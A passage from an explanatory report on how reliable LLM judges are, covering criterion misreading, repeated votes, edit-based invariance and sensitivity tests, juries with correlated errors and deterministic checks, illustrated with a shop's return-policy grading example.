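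In the second, the judge adds a requirement that the criterion doesn't contain. Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that described GitHub's filters for code matching public sources, because the answer did not explicitly call the filters a necessary safeguard.

A judge can also replace the criterion with a more familiar one. One criterion required the agent to reply in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro passed an agent that replied in English, on the ground that the user had written in English. Replying in the user's language is sensible in most conversations, which is probably why the judge accepted it.

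Models with similar scores made different mistakes. Peng and colleagues compared the errors of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and found that two models' sets of errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records. A model's strictness could also vary with the type of output. GPT-5.4 often added requirements when it judged coding records but accepted partial answers in research reports, while Claude Opus 4.7 was lenient on coding and strict about facts and format in reports. The shop therefore can't assume that a judge known to be strict will be strict about return windows.

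Telling the judge to be stricter is an unreliable remedy. On a fifth of the dataset, a prompt that demanded explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on coding records by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt. Kimi is an exception, since it was the strongest of the six models tested but had the second-largest change. The sample probably contained only about 30 failing coding items, so some of these changes may be noise.

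Partial credit was also a problem in *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of the values that AI agents express through their actions. Three psychologists and an LLM judge used the same rubrics to score 100 records of agents at work, rating each criterion from 0 to 2, where 1 meant partly satisfied. The judge and the psychologists agreed exactly on 91.8% of the 1,080 criterion scores. In the most common disagreement, the psychologists gave a 1 and the judge gave a 2.

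The psychologists' instructions may explain part of this, because they required the lower defensible score in unclear cases. If the judge did not have the same rule, its specification was slightly different. Chance may explain other disagreements, since five calls to the judge gave the same criterion score 94.8% of the time, but chance alone would not favour the higher score.

For the shop, an over-crediting judge might count vague advice to "get in touch" as telling a customer how to start a return. A binary criterion doesn't remove this problem, because the judge still has to decide whether a partial answer is enough. But the criterion can state the minimum an answer must include, such as a link to the returns page or the name of the form.

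### What repeated votes can correct

Peng and colleagues also tested whether a judge is more accurate when it grades the same item several times and the majority verdict is used. They ran six judges at temperature 1 with up to nine votes. On research reports, no judge gained more than 1.2 points. On coding records, four of the six gained about 3 to 4.5 points at best, and most of the improvement came within the first three to five votes.

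On the coding records, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.6 points higher with three votes than with one, but 3.6 points lower with nine.

To see why, let p be the probability that one run gives the gold verdict on a particular item. If the runs are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If a judge's single verdict has a 0.8 chance of being correct, taking the majority of three independent verdicts raises that chance to about 0.90. If the chance is 0.3, the majority vote lowers it to about 0.22. In general, adding votes makes the result more likely to match the verdict the judge already tends to give, whether or not that verdict is correct.

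GPT-OSS-120B usually gave the wrong verdict on about a fifth of the coding items. On these items, a single vote was right 10.5% of the time and a majority vote of seven was right only 2.4% of the time. Voting therefore helps only with errors that vary between runs. If the judge usually accepts a 60-day answer because it sounds plausible, the shop has to change the judge, the evidence or the criterion instead of adding votes.

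### Edits that should change the verdict

A small edit can reveal whether a judge is following a criterion, without the expense of labelling thousands of outputs. *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, an August 2026 paper, measures each of the two conditions introduced in the first section, that a verdict should stay the same after irrelevant edits and that it should change after relevant ones.

For a fixed criterion, let J(x) be the judge's verdict on output x, and let T(x) be the same output after an edit T. An edit is construct-preserving if the correct verdict is the same for x and T(x), and construct-changing if it is different. Then

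S = Pr[J(x) = J(T(x))] for construct-preserving edits,

R = Pr[J(x) ≠ J(T(x))] for construct-changing edits.

S is called invariance and R is construct sensitivity. (This S has nothing to do with the weighted score S in earlier sections.)

An edit's type depends on the criterion, not on the edit's size. A rude rewrite changes the correct verdict on politeness but preserves the one on the return window. Changing one digit can reverse the correct verdict on the return window, while a complete rewrite can preserve it.

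S and R can vary independently because they concern separate sets of edits. Suppose a judge keeps its verdict with probability s after any construct-preserving edit and changes it with probability r after any construct-changing edit. Since s and r can each take any value between 0 and 1, a judge with a high S can have any R.

S and R are both necessary because a single combined score would hide how a judge fails. A judge that passes everything has S = 1 and R = 0, and one that reverses its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Both judges are useless, for different reasons, yet the average of S and R is 0.5 for each.

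Even the pair can miss wrong verdicts, because R counts any change of verdict as a success. A judge that passes the 60-day answer and fails the corrected 30-day answer gets full credit on R, although both verdicts are wrong. If the shop knows the correct verdicts, it should also check the judge's verdicts on both versions against them.

The proof shows only what is possible, so the paper also tested how seven real judges behave when deciding whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Each judge gave a graded score, and the researchers chose the cut-off that turned scores into verdicts. A cut-off that makes the verdict harder to change usually raises S and lowers R. To compare the judges fairly, the researchers used cut-offs at which every judge had an S of at least 0.90.

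On average, the judges changed their verdicts after 5.5% of the edits that should have made no difference (S = 0.945) and 31.9% of those that should have (R = 0.319). They clearly responded to the meaning of the claims, but they missed about two-thirds of the changes that should have altered their verdicts. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest R, 0.561, with an S of 0.917. Llama 4 Scout had the lowest R, 0.093.

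The average of 0.319 is not a general estimate of how much judges miss. Most of the seven judges were small or low-cost models, and a looser cut-off would have caught more changes but raised more false alarms. Some judges' scores also clustered on a few values, which limited the choice of cut-offs. GLM-4.7-Flash, with an R of 0.168, had only two usable cut-offs.

### Scope, strength and the human labels

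The construct-changing edits made claims stronger than the evidence allowed, either by widening their scope or by stating them more firmly. For example, if the original claim was that a method may improve performance in one river basin, a scope edit could extend it to all basins, while a strength edit could remove "may" and leave the basin unchanged. Other scope edits widened the population or strengthened a quantifier, and other strength edits removed conditions or added words such as "substantially".

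The researchers needed to know whether each edit changed the correct verdict. If a language model had decided this, the test would have compared one model's judgment with another's and missed errors that both models made. One family of models therefore wrote the edits, a second checked them, and three people assigned the final labels. These annotators saw both sentences and the evidence, without knowing which sentence was the original, and decided which one, if either, claimed too much.

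Average agreement between two annotators on the 478 labelled pairs was 85.2%. The study kept 246 of the 288 construct-changing edits and 96 of the 190 construct-preserving ones.

The study dropped many of its construct-preserving edits, which narrows what S measures. Two kinds of edit made sentences longer, by padding them or describing something in more detail, and the annotators did not agree often enough on whether these changed the claim. One annotator thought that a more precise description altered what a sentence asserted, while the other two rarely did. The study excluded both kinds, leaving only changes in formatting, formality and word order. A judge that is easily swayed by padding could therefore still have a high S.

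The judges caught scope edits more often than strength edits, with an average R of 0.383 against 0.262. The difference had the same direction for all seven judges, although for one it was only 0.003. The two groups also overlap:

| Edit | Type | R |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening a quantifier | Scope | 0.445 |
| Extending the claim to another domain | Scope | 0.445 |
| Removing conditions | Strength | 0.379 |
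| Presenting one observation as a general fact | Scope | 0.358 |
| Widening the population | Scope | 0.299 |
| Adding an intensifier | Strength | 0.235 |
| Removing a hedge | Strength | 0.210 |

After seeing the data, the researchers tried a different grouping, which explained 50% of the variation between these edits, compared with 40% for the grouping by scope and strength. The results for single edits are therefore more reliable than the division into two types. The judges often failed to react when an edit removed a word such as "may".

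Some of the paper's claims go beyond its experiments. The abstract presents scope and strength as responding in opposite ways when a model is under pressure to be accurate, but the results section lists this as not measured. The paper also describes a test of whether combining several judgments raises S without raising R, but gives no results.

All of the measurements also concern one construct, overclaiming in science. Removing the word "may" is a subtle change, whereas "60 days" contradicts a number in the shop's criterion, so judges may well have a much higher R on return windows. The shop can test this by taking 50 correct answers and changing only the number of days. It doesn't need annotators, because the policy determines the correct verdict.

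### Labels that surface cues can predict

Agreement with gold labels is weaker evidence that a grader applies the criterion if the grader can predict those labels without doing so. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* tests whether this is possible by training simple classifiers on five public sets of labels. The classifiers used features such as an answer's length, punctuation and short character strings, and were not given the question.

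Four of the five sets contain pairs of answers, so guessing would be right half the time. The best classifiers picked the preferred answer in 67.4% of pairs from MT-Bench, 62.4% from both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 54.7% from RM-Bench. Accuracy was probably lowest on RM-Bench because its designers included several levels of style for every pair, which makes style a poor clue to the right answer.

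Controlling a surface feature does not necessarily stop it from predicting which answer is preferred. RewardBench limited the length of preferred answers so that a model could not succeed by favouring long ones. As a result, choosing the shorter answer is right in 59.7% of pairs.

The labels could still be correct despite these results, since people may prefer longer answers on MT-Bench because those answers contain more useful information. But the results change what counts as a good score. Zheng and colleagues found that two people agreed on about 81% of MT-Bench votes when neither called a tie. If surface features alone give 67%, human agreement is about 14 points above what a judge could reach from style alone. A score of 70% is therefore almost no evidence that a judge uses anything beyond style, though a judge that scores 85% must be using other information.

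The clue is strongest when the label depends on how the answer was generated. In a dataset built partly by the same researchers, preferred and rejected answers were generated under different conditions, and a classifier identified the preferred one in 99.6% of pairs.

The shop could easily make this mistake by taking its correct answers from the current assistant and its wrong ones from an older, wordier version. A judge that marks long answers wrong would then agree almost perfectly with the gold labels without checking the return window. Creating each wrong answer by changing only the number of days in a correct one removes the difference in length.

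### Whether a judge keeps the criteria apart

Some judges score several criteria and then give an overall verdict. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the verdict follows from the scores and whether the scores measure different things.

They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. The judge compared two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall preference. Schematic adherence is the share of the variation in overall verdicts that the criterion scores explain. For comparison i, let oᵢ be the overall verdict and fᵢⱼ the score on criterion j. The basic model is

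oᵢ = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼfᵢⱼ + εᵢ,

where βⱼ is the weight the judge appears to give criterion j, and εᵢ is what the scores leave unexplained. A second version adds squares and products of the scores, in case the judge combines them in a more complicated way. It explained only two to four percentage points more.

| Judge | Variation left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
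| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–91% |

Feuer and colleagues interpret the unexplained variation as a failure to follow the rubric, but it could also arise because they prompted the judge to decide how much each criterion mattered for the task. A judge that gave correctness more weight on a maths question and style more weight on a poem would be following the prompt, and the model above would still fit badly because it uses the same weights for every task.

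Failed outputs may also have added noise, because the program recorded no preference when it could not read a judgment. This affected at least 7.9% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's judgments in every setting. These judges are also long out of date. The high figures are a good reason to inspect a judge's overall verdicts, but they don't establish how often the judge ignored the criteria.

The shop's contract avoids the problem because a program calculates the total from the criterion verdicts and the written weights. The judge never gives an overall verdict, so it can't contradict its own scores. This doesn't help if the judge fails to distinguish the criteria when scoring them.

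That second problem is called factor collapse. In Feuer and colleagues' first setting, most pairs of criteria had a rank correlation above 0.93. A judge that favors an answer overall might give it high marks on every criterion, in which case five criteria provide little more information than one.

But high correlations between criteria can also reflect real differences in quality. The models in that setting ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. A model as weak as OPT-125M probably gives answers that are incorrect, incomplete and badly written, so even a perfect judge's scores on these criteria would be correlated. The same difficulty arose in Zhu's work on KR-20, and gold labels resolve it in the same way. If the judge's scores are much more strongly correlated across criteria than the gold labels for the same answers, the judge is probably mixing the criteria.

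Asking about one criterion at a time does not settle whether the judge's verdict tracks that criterion. When Feuer and colleagues did this, the models' scores changed greatly but their ranking stayed largely the same. A team that only wants to know which assistant is better may not notice the change, but a team with a fixed pass threshold will. The experiment doesn't show which set of scores is more accurate, although Peng and colleagues found that grading four or five criteria in one call made judges less accurate on coding records.

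Editing an answer tests this more directly. If the shop makes an answer rude and changes nothing else, the politeness verdict should change from pass to fail and the return-window verdict should stay the same. If both change, the tone has affected the judge's verdict on the facts. One edit can therefore measure construct sensitivity on one criterion and invariance on the others.

### Changing the criterion instead of the answer

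A judge can also be tested by keeping the answer the same and changing the criterion so that the correct verdict reverses. If the shop changes "gives 30 days" to "gives 60 days" in the criterion, the original answer about headphones should pass. A judge that still marks it as failing must be relying on something other than the criterion.

In *When Accuracy Hides Path Dependence*, Uyar calls the ability to pass this kind of test "criterion fidelity". The paper is undated, comes from an independent researcher and covers only two small open models, so it is better evidence for the method than for how well current judges perform.

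Uyar gave the judge two answers and four versions of a criterion: the original, two paraphrases, and one that reversed the correct choice. The judge had to choose the same winner under the original and both paraphrases, and the other answer under the reversed version. It saw every pair of answers in both orders, and Uyar averaged the results.

In the harder of two tasks, the judge compared two short biographies of the same person. Both were true, but each contained a fact the other lacked, such as a different field of work. The rubric gave more weight to one of these facts, and the reversed rubric gave more weight to the other. The judge therefore had to use the rubric, not its own knowledge, to pick the winner. In the easier task, the judge decided which of two answers matched an answer key, and the reversed version changed the key.

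| Task and judge | Correct with the original criterion | Correct with all four versions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key, Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 98.3% |
| Answer key, Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 97.2% |
| Biographies, Qwen2.5-14B | 78.3% | 49.8% |
| Biographies, Llama 3.1 8B | 72.7% | 21.7% |

Part of the large drop from the first column to the second for the biographies is automatic, because getting four verdicts right is harder than getting one. If Qwen had a 78.3% chance of being right on each version independently, it would get all four right only 38% of the time. Qwen did better than that, and Llama did worse than the 28% expected from the same calculation.

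The comparison is more useful when limited to pairs that the judge got right with the original criterion. When the meaning was reversed, Qwen chose the new winner 74.0% of the time and Llama 42.9%. When only the wording changed, Qwen was right on both paraphrases 89.6% of the time and Llama 77.5%. Two correct verdicts on paraphrases should be harder to get than one on the reversed criterion, so the lower rates under reversal are fairly strong evidence that both models underreacted to a change in meaning.

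Much of the judges' error came from the order of the answers. In the biography task, swapping the order changed Llama's choice for 94.4% of the criterion versions. A stricter instruction to follow the criterion made this worse, and Llama then chose the first answer in 99.4% of cases. The same instruction raised Qwen's share of fully correct sets from 49.8% to 67.0%. But order can't explain all of Qwen's errors, because a gap between the two measures remained even among the sets where its choice didn't depend on order.

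The shop can run a simpler version because its judge grades one answer at a time. It needs a few answers that give return windows of 30, 45 and 60 days, which the judge grades against a criterion that names each window in turn. Only answers that match the window in the criterion should pass. If the shop later extends its return window to 45 days, the same test will show whether the judge applies the new rule or still favours 30.

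## Juries and the independence of their votes

If one judge sometimes misapplies a criterion, one remedy is to ask several judges and take the majority verdict. The argument for such a jury goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that every voter has the same chance, above one half, of being right, and that voters err independently. Under these assumptions, a majority is right more often than any single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows.

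The previous section's formula for three runs of one judge also applies to three different judges. If each is right 80% of the time, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five such judges, the majority would be right 94.2% of the time, and with nine, 98.0%.

Independence is the harder condition to meet. Judges that never communicate can still make the same mistakes, because they read the same answer and some answers are harder to judge than others. Suppose each judge is right on 95% of the easier three-quarters of the shop's answers but only 35% of the rest, perhaps because those give a date instead of a number of days. Each judge's overall accuracy is 80%. A majority of three is right on 99.3% of the easy answers and 28.2% of the hard ones, or 81.5% overall, which is 1.5 points better than a single judge. With independent errors, the gain would be 9.6 points.

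*Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a paper on trading signals from language models, gives a formula for three voters with the same accuracy *p* and the same correlation between their errors. As the correlation rises from 0 to 1, the majority's accuracy falls from 3*p*² − 2*p*³ to *p*. For judges that are right 80% of the time, the model gives:

| Correlation between errors | Accuracy of a majority of three |
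|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% |
| 0.25 | 84.3% |
| 0.5 | 81.6% |
| 1 | 80.0% |

The three models in the paper had an error correlation of 0.96. Their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, whereas independent voters would have been right 64.9% of the time.

### The effective number of votes

A formula from survey statistics converts this correlation into a number of votes. Suppose *k* judges' errors each have variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is φ. The variance of the judges' average is then

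σ² × (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) / *k*.

The average of *n* independent votes has variance σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

With nine judges and φ = 0.391, the effective number of independent votes is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18. If φ stays the same, adding judges cannot raise this number above 1/φ, or 2.56.

The formula describes how much an average varies, not how accurate the jury is. Two juries may each be equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, even if one is right 70% of the time and the other 95%. Calculating φ also requires gold labels, because φ depends on the judges' errors and not just their agreement.

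### Nine judges worth about two votes

The figures in that example come from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the tests concerned language inference. In the MNLI and SNLI datasets, a judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the better of two explanations. Kohli took 1,000 items from each of these three datasets and used the most common answer among 100 human annotators as the gold label. Another 1,000 items came from RewardBench.

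Kohli then estimated each judge's pattern of errors and simulated nine judges that made those errors independently. In the language-inference simulations, Kohli accounted for how much people disagreed about each item, to avoid attributing errors on hard items to a flaw the judges shared.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Jury | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
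| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the three language-inference datasets, the jury was 8 to 22 points less accurate than the simulation predicted. It beat the best single judge on MNLI, by two items in 1,000, and lost to it on the other two. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the MNLI items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

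Mixing model families did little to reduce the correlation between judges' errors. The average correlation was only about 0.05 higher for pairs from the same company than for pairs from different companies, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.603), came from different companies. Rewording the prompts barely changed the number of effective votes, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

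More complex ways of combining the votes also helped little. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes, without gold labels, while accuracy weighting uses gold labels to give better judges more influence. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the jury's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for judges who err independently. A method that also accounts for correlations between the judges' errors closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench, but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI. No weighting can help when every judge gives the same wrong verdict.

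The main limit of these results is that people also disagree about many of the language-inference items. If 51 annotators choose one label and 49 choose another, nine judges that all choose the second are counted as sharing an error, although almost as many people chose their label as the gold label. Kohli drew a third of each sample from the items with the most disagreement, and 36 of the 51 MNLI items that every judge got wrong came from that third.

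Ambiguity probably isn't the whole explanation, though. The jury was worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, and RewardBench has fixed correct answers, which leaves less room for ambiguity. Nine effective votes was also an unrealistic target, since even ten simulated annotators, whose votes were drawn from the human answers to each item, were worth only 4.0 to 5.8. None of the tests used rubric criteria like the shop's, so the shop would have to measure the correlation on its own answers.

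A much larger jury was no better by this measure. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 models on the same three language-inference datasets and found 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. When the aim was to reproduce the spread of human opinion instead of the most common answer, the 32 judges did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn people.

Li and colleagues found that the five or seven most accurate models never formed the best jury of that size. Replacing one or two strong but redundant members with weaker ones that made different errors raised the jury's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The researchers selected the juries and measured the gain on the same items, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

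### One judge asked several times

A jury can also consist of one model that votes repeatedly. Yang and colleagues tested such juries at temperature 0.7 in their study of how scores change when the judge changes. On LLMBar, the correlation between errors was 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models. These values are much higher than the 0.391 Kohli reported for different models, as expected when a judge repeats its own mistakes.

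They used a beta-binomial model to predict how accurate such a jury will be. In this model, each item has its own probability *q* that a single vote is right, and *q* follows a beta distribution across items with parameters *ps* and (1 − *p*)*s*, where *p* is the judge's average accuracy and *s* = 1/φ − 1. The jury's predicted accuracy is the probability that most of its votes are right, averaged over this distribution.

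When φ is close to 1, *s* is close to 0, and *q* is close to 0 or 1 for almost every item. The judge then gets an item right nearly every time or wrong nearly every time, so extra votes change little. For example, with *p* = 0.80 and φ = 0.7, the majority of three votes would be right 80.5% of the time, compared with 89.6% if the votes were independent.

On LLMBar, the median prediction error fell from 7.8 percentage points under the independence assumption to 0.8 with the correction. On PandaLM, another set of comparisons, it fell from 9.3 to 0.4. Part of this improvement is automatic, because the correlation is estimated from the same votes whose majority the model then predicts. A stricter test would estimate φ on one set of items and predict the jury's accuracy on another.

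The smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, scored 0.463 with one vote, 0.475 with three and 0.482 with five. Since its accuracy was below one half, five independent votes should have lowered the score to about 0.43, while under the beta-binomial model it should have barely changed. The rise is about eight comparisons out of 419, so it may be due to chance.

Juries that mixed different models also did worse than independent judges would have. This result and the small gains from repeated votes on RuVerBench suggest that a team should measure the correlation between its judges before adding more.

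### Juries that beat a single judge

The evidence in favour of juries begins with *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), which proposed replacing one large judge with a panel of smaller models from different companies. A panel of Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 judged whether answers to factual questions matched reference answers, and it agreed with human annotators more closely than GPT-4 did on all three datasets. On Natural Questions, the panel's kappa was 0.763, compared with 0.627 for GPT-4.

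GPT-4 was a weak baseline on this task. It seemed to draw on outside knowledge instead of comparing the two answers, and telling it not to "overthink" raised its kappa to 0.725. The panel's own three members are a more demanding baseline. The panel scored higher than all three on two datasets, by no more than 0.014, and lower than Haiku on the third.

The panel also diluted each model's preference for its own answers. Verga and colleagues compared judges' scores for different models with those of human annotators. The differences had a standard deviation of 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5. A jury can therefore be fairer to the models it compares even if it is hardly more accurate than its best member.

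Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and more recent test in *SynthAVE*. Their judges read a product description and decided whether a stated attribute, such as the colour, was correct, incorrect or impossible to determine. The 21 judges, seven models with three prompts each, assessed 12,726 synthetic products. The average correlation between their errors was 0.36, so the jury was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, only slightly more than Kohli's. But its majority vote was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge.

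Varying the model helped more than varying the prompt. The average error correlation was 0.53 between prompts for the same model and 0.34 between models. Three models with one prompt each averaged 91.8%, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

The reference labels favour the jury, however. Each product came with an intended label, and Scarinci and colleagues accepted that label without human review if the jury's majority agreed with it. The jury was therefore counted as correct on all the products labelled this way, which made up 88.9% of the total. An expert checked 400 of these labels and overturned 12, which implies that about 2% of all the products have a wrong label that the jury agreed with. Correcting those labels would lower the jury's accuracy to about 93%. The best judge's accuracy could rise or fall, depending on how often it disagreed with the jury on those products.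 By my calculation from these figures, the jury would keep its lead unless the best judge was right on about three-quarters of the mislabelled products.

### Which judge the jury has to beat

These studies conflict less than they seem to, because the answer depends on which single judge the jury has to beat:

| Study | Average member | Best member, found afterwards | Jury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, on MNLI | 67.5% | 71.8% | 72.0% |
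| Scarinci and colleagues | 88.0% | 92.1% | 95.2% |

Both juries clearly beat their average member, so a team that has no gold labels and would pick a judge more or less at random can expect a jury to do better. A jury also avoids the risk of relying on a single very poor judge, since the judges in *SynthAVE* ranged from 76% to 92%.

A jury can be less accurate than its best member even when its votes are independent. For example, if three independent judges are right 95%, 70% and 70% of the time, their majority is right only 88.9% of the time, because the two weaker judges can outvote the strong one. But Kohli identified the best of nine judges by comparing them all with the gold labels, which a team can't do for answers it hasn't labelled.

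In practice, the relevant alternative to a jury is the single judge that did best on an earlier labelled sample. That judge may not be the best on the next task. In Kohli's study, Qwen3-32B was the most accurate on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. A small sample can also lead to the wrong choice of judge, because with 100 labelled answers a measured accuracy of 90% could easily be off by five percentage points.

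Human labels can also improve the jury itself. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Jury-on-Demand, which chooses a new jury for each answer. It trains a model for each of ten judges to predict whether that judge's score will be close to a human's, using features such as the text's length, readability and topic. It then picks the judges with the highest predicted reliability and weights their scores by that reliability.

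One test asked whether answers stuck to the documents they were supposed to draw on. The measure was Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and around 0 when they are unrelated:

| Method | Kendall's tau with human scores |
|---|---|
| Jury-on-Demand | 0.68 |
| All ten judges, with weights learned from human scores | 0.65 |
| Best single judge | 0.63 |
| All ten judges, with equal weights | 0.58 |

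The plain average did worse than the best single judge, as in most of Kohli's tests, while both methods that learned from human scores did better than that judge. Choosing a jury for each answer scored only 0.03 higher than using fixed weights. Part of its advantage came from avoiding judges on the kinds of answers they judged poorly. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash often gave full marks to long answers that the documents didn't support, so Jury-on-Demand rarely chose it for those.

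Jury-on-Demand needs human scores for training, and what it learned transferred only partly to new subject areas. If the shop's staff have labelled enough answers to train it, they can also use those labels to find the best single judge. They should then compare the jury with that judge on answers they didn't use to train the jury or choose the judge.

### Majority, unanimity and the two kinds of error

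A jury's rule also determines which errors it makes. The judge in the first section passed 94% of the answers with the right return window and 50% of those with the wrong one. Three independent judges with the same error rates would give these results:

| Rule | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 94% | 50% |
| At least two of three must pass the answer | 99% | 50% |
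| All three must pass the answer | 84% | 12.5% |

A majority vote catches no more of the wrong answers here than a single judge does, because each judge is right about them only half the time. Requiring a unanimous pass would reduce the false passes among the shop's 100 answers, 90 of which are right, from 5 to about 1, but it would raise the false fails from 5 to about 14. This is worthwhile if a false pass costs the shop more than about two and a half times as much as a false fail.

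Real judges are not independent, so the effect is smaller. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026) tested unanimous juries on 492 database queries written by six language models. The researchers ran each query on ten databases to check whether it was correct, then had the same six models judge it. They tested every possible jury of one to six members.

The summary measure was the share of correct queries accepted minus the share of incorrect ones accepted (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). The best single judges scored just under 0.4. Some judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the incorrect ones. The best juries of two or three scored only slightly higher than the best single judges, which suggests that their members accepted many of the same incorrect queries. Juries of four or five accepted few incorrect queries but rejected more of the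 correct ones.

A jury's performance depended on its members as well as its size. Juries that included the weaker models tended to rank near the bottom for their size, and the same jury could judge one model's queries well and another's poorly. The shop should therefore test a jury on its own assistant's answers. Ullah and Serwadda did not test majority voting, so their results don't show which rule is better overall.

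The result also depends on whether the judges vote on each criterion or on the whole answer. Suppose an answer must meet three criteria, and each of three judges finds that it fails a different one. The answer then passes each criterion by two votes to one, so it passes overall. A vote on the whole answer would fail it unanimously, because each judge found a failure. If the three objections are isolated mistakes, voting by criterion corrects them. It also shows which criterion the judges disagreed on, which a vote on the whole answer would not show.

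### When every judge misreads the criterion

Majority voting makes a jury less accurate than a single judge when a criterion's wording makes each judge more likely to be wrong than right. Under the shop's original return-window criterion, for example, an answer failed if it gave the correct last day for a return but not "30 days". If each judge using that wording reaches the right verdict 20% of the time, a majority of three independent judges is right 10.4% of the time and a majority of nine 2.0% of the time, so the only fix is to change the criterion.

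*SynthAVE* reports a similar misreading. One product was a wall clock whose stated attribute was having no alarm. The description didn't mention an alarm, so the right verdict was that the attribute couldn't be determined. Most of the 21 judges called the attribute correct, apparently because they took the lack of any mention as confirmation.

Unanimity is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and its value varies with the task. On MNLI, when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. In *SynthAVE*, an expert checked 100 unanimous verdicts and overturned none. The shop can find out which case it resembles by having staff check a sample of the unanimous verdicts as well as the disputed ones.

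Replacing one judge's vote with a vote from a better source can correct a jury's wrong verdict only if the jury was closely split. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven judges assess 3,241 computer programs, then replaced one judge's vote with the result of running some of each program's tests. This could change the verdict only if the judges split 4–3, which happened for 16.2% of the programs. Of the jury's 569 errors, 370 had a wider margin, so changing one vote could not have corrected them.

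Replacing a vote on the majority side with a test result raised the jury's accuracy from 82.4% to 85.6%. The test result alone, without the judges, was 87.6% accurate. This comparison favours the tests, because the gold label came from running the full set of tests and the replacement vote came from a subset of them. A program that passes the full set also passes the subset, so the test result could never wrongly fail a program.

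## Deterministic checks and what they can decide

The software tests in Shu's study are deterministic checks, programs that return the same verdict every time for the same output. The table lists the main kinds, starting with those that allow the least variation in how an output does its job:

| Check | What the program does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| String or schema test | Looks for a feature of the text or its format | The answer has fewer than 120 words |
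| Exact match after normalisation | Removes differences such as capitals and spaces, then compares the text with a reference answer | "30 Days" matches "30 days" |
| Numeric tolerance | Accepts numbers close to the reference | A refund of $49.99 matches $50.00 |
| Unit test | Runs submitted code on chosen inputs and checks the results | Given a purchase date, a function returns the last day for a return |
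| Final-state comparison | Compares the files or records an agent leaves behind with a reference | The orders database shows one refund, to the right customer |

Two database queries can look different and still return the same rows, so comparing results avoids penalising an output for its wording. In their jury study, Ullah and Serwadda therefore compared each query's results with those of a human-written query, after putting rows and numbers into a standard format. They required a match on all ten databases, which made a wrong query less likely to pass by luck.

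### When a program can decide a criterion

Suppose the shop uses its 120-word limit to test whether answers are concise. The program is perfectly reliable, but it passes a 90-word answer that states the return window three times and fails a 130-word answer that explains a complicated case with no unnecessary words.

A deterministic check is valid if it gives the correct verdict on every output it may have to grade. This requires the criterion to be equivalent to a property that a program can compute from the output and the supplied evidence. "Has fewer than 120 words" meets this requirement once somebody has decided what counts as a word, but "is concise" does not, because no known formula separates concise answers from wordy ones.

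One way to rely on deterministic checks is to choose criteria that a program can assess. IFEval, a 2023 benchmark of instruction following, uses only instructions that code can verify, such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning a keyword at least three times. The verdicts are easy to defend, but they provide little evidence of whether a model can follow an instruction such as "keep it simple".

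Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs, can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of automatic graders, makes this point and cites an audit of five Lean benchmarks that found some statements with no real content and others that were impossible to prove.

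An invalid check can fail a valid output or pass an invalid one. Either error can come from the specification, the program or the reference answer:

| Source of the error | Fails a valid output | Passes an invalid output |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The task describes one repair, but the tests require three | A word limit stands in for concision |
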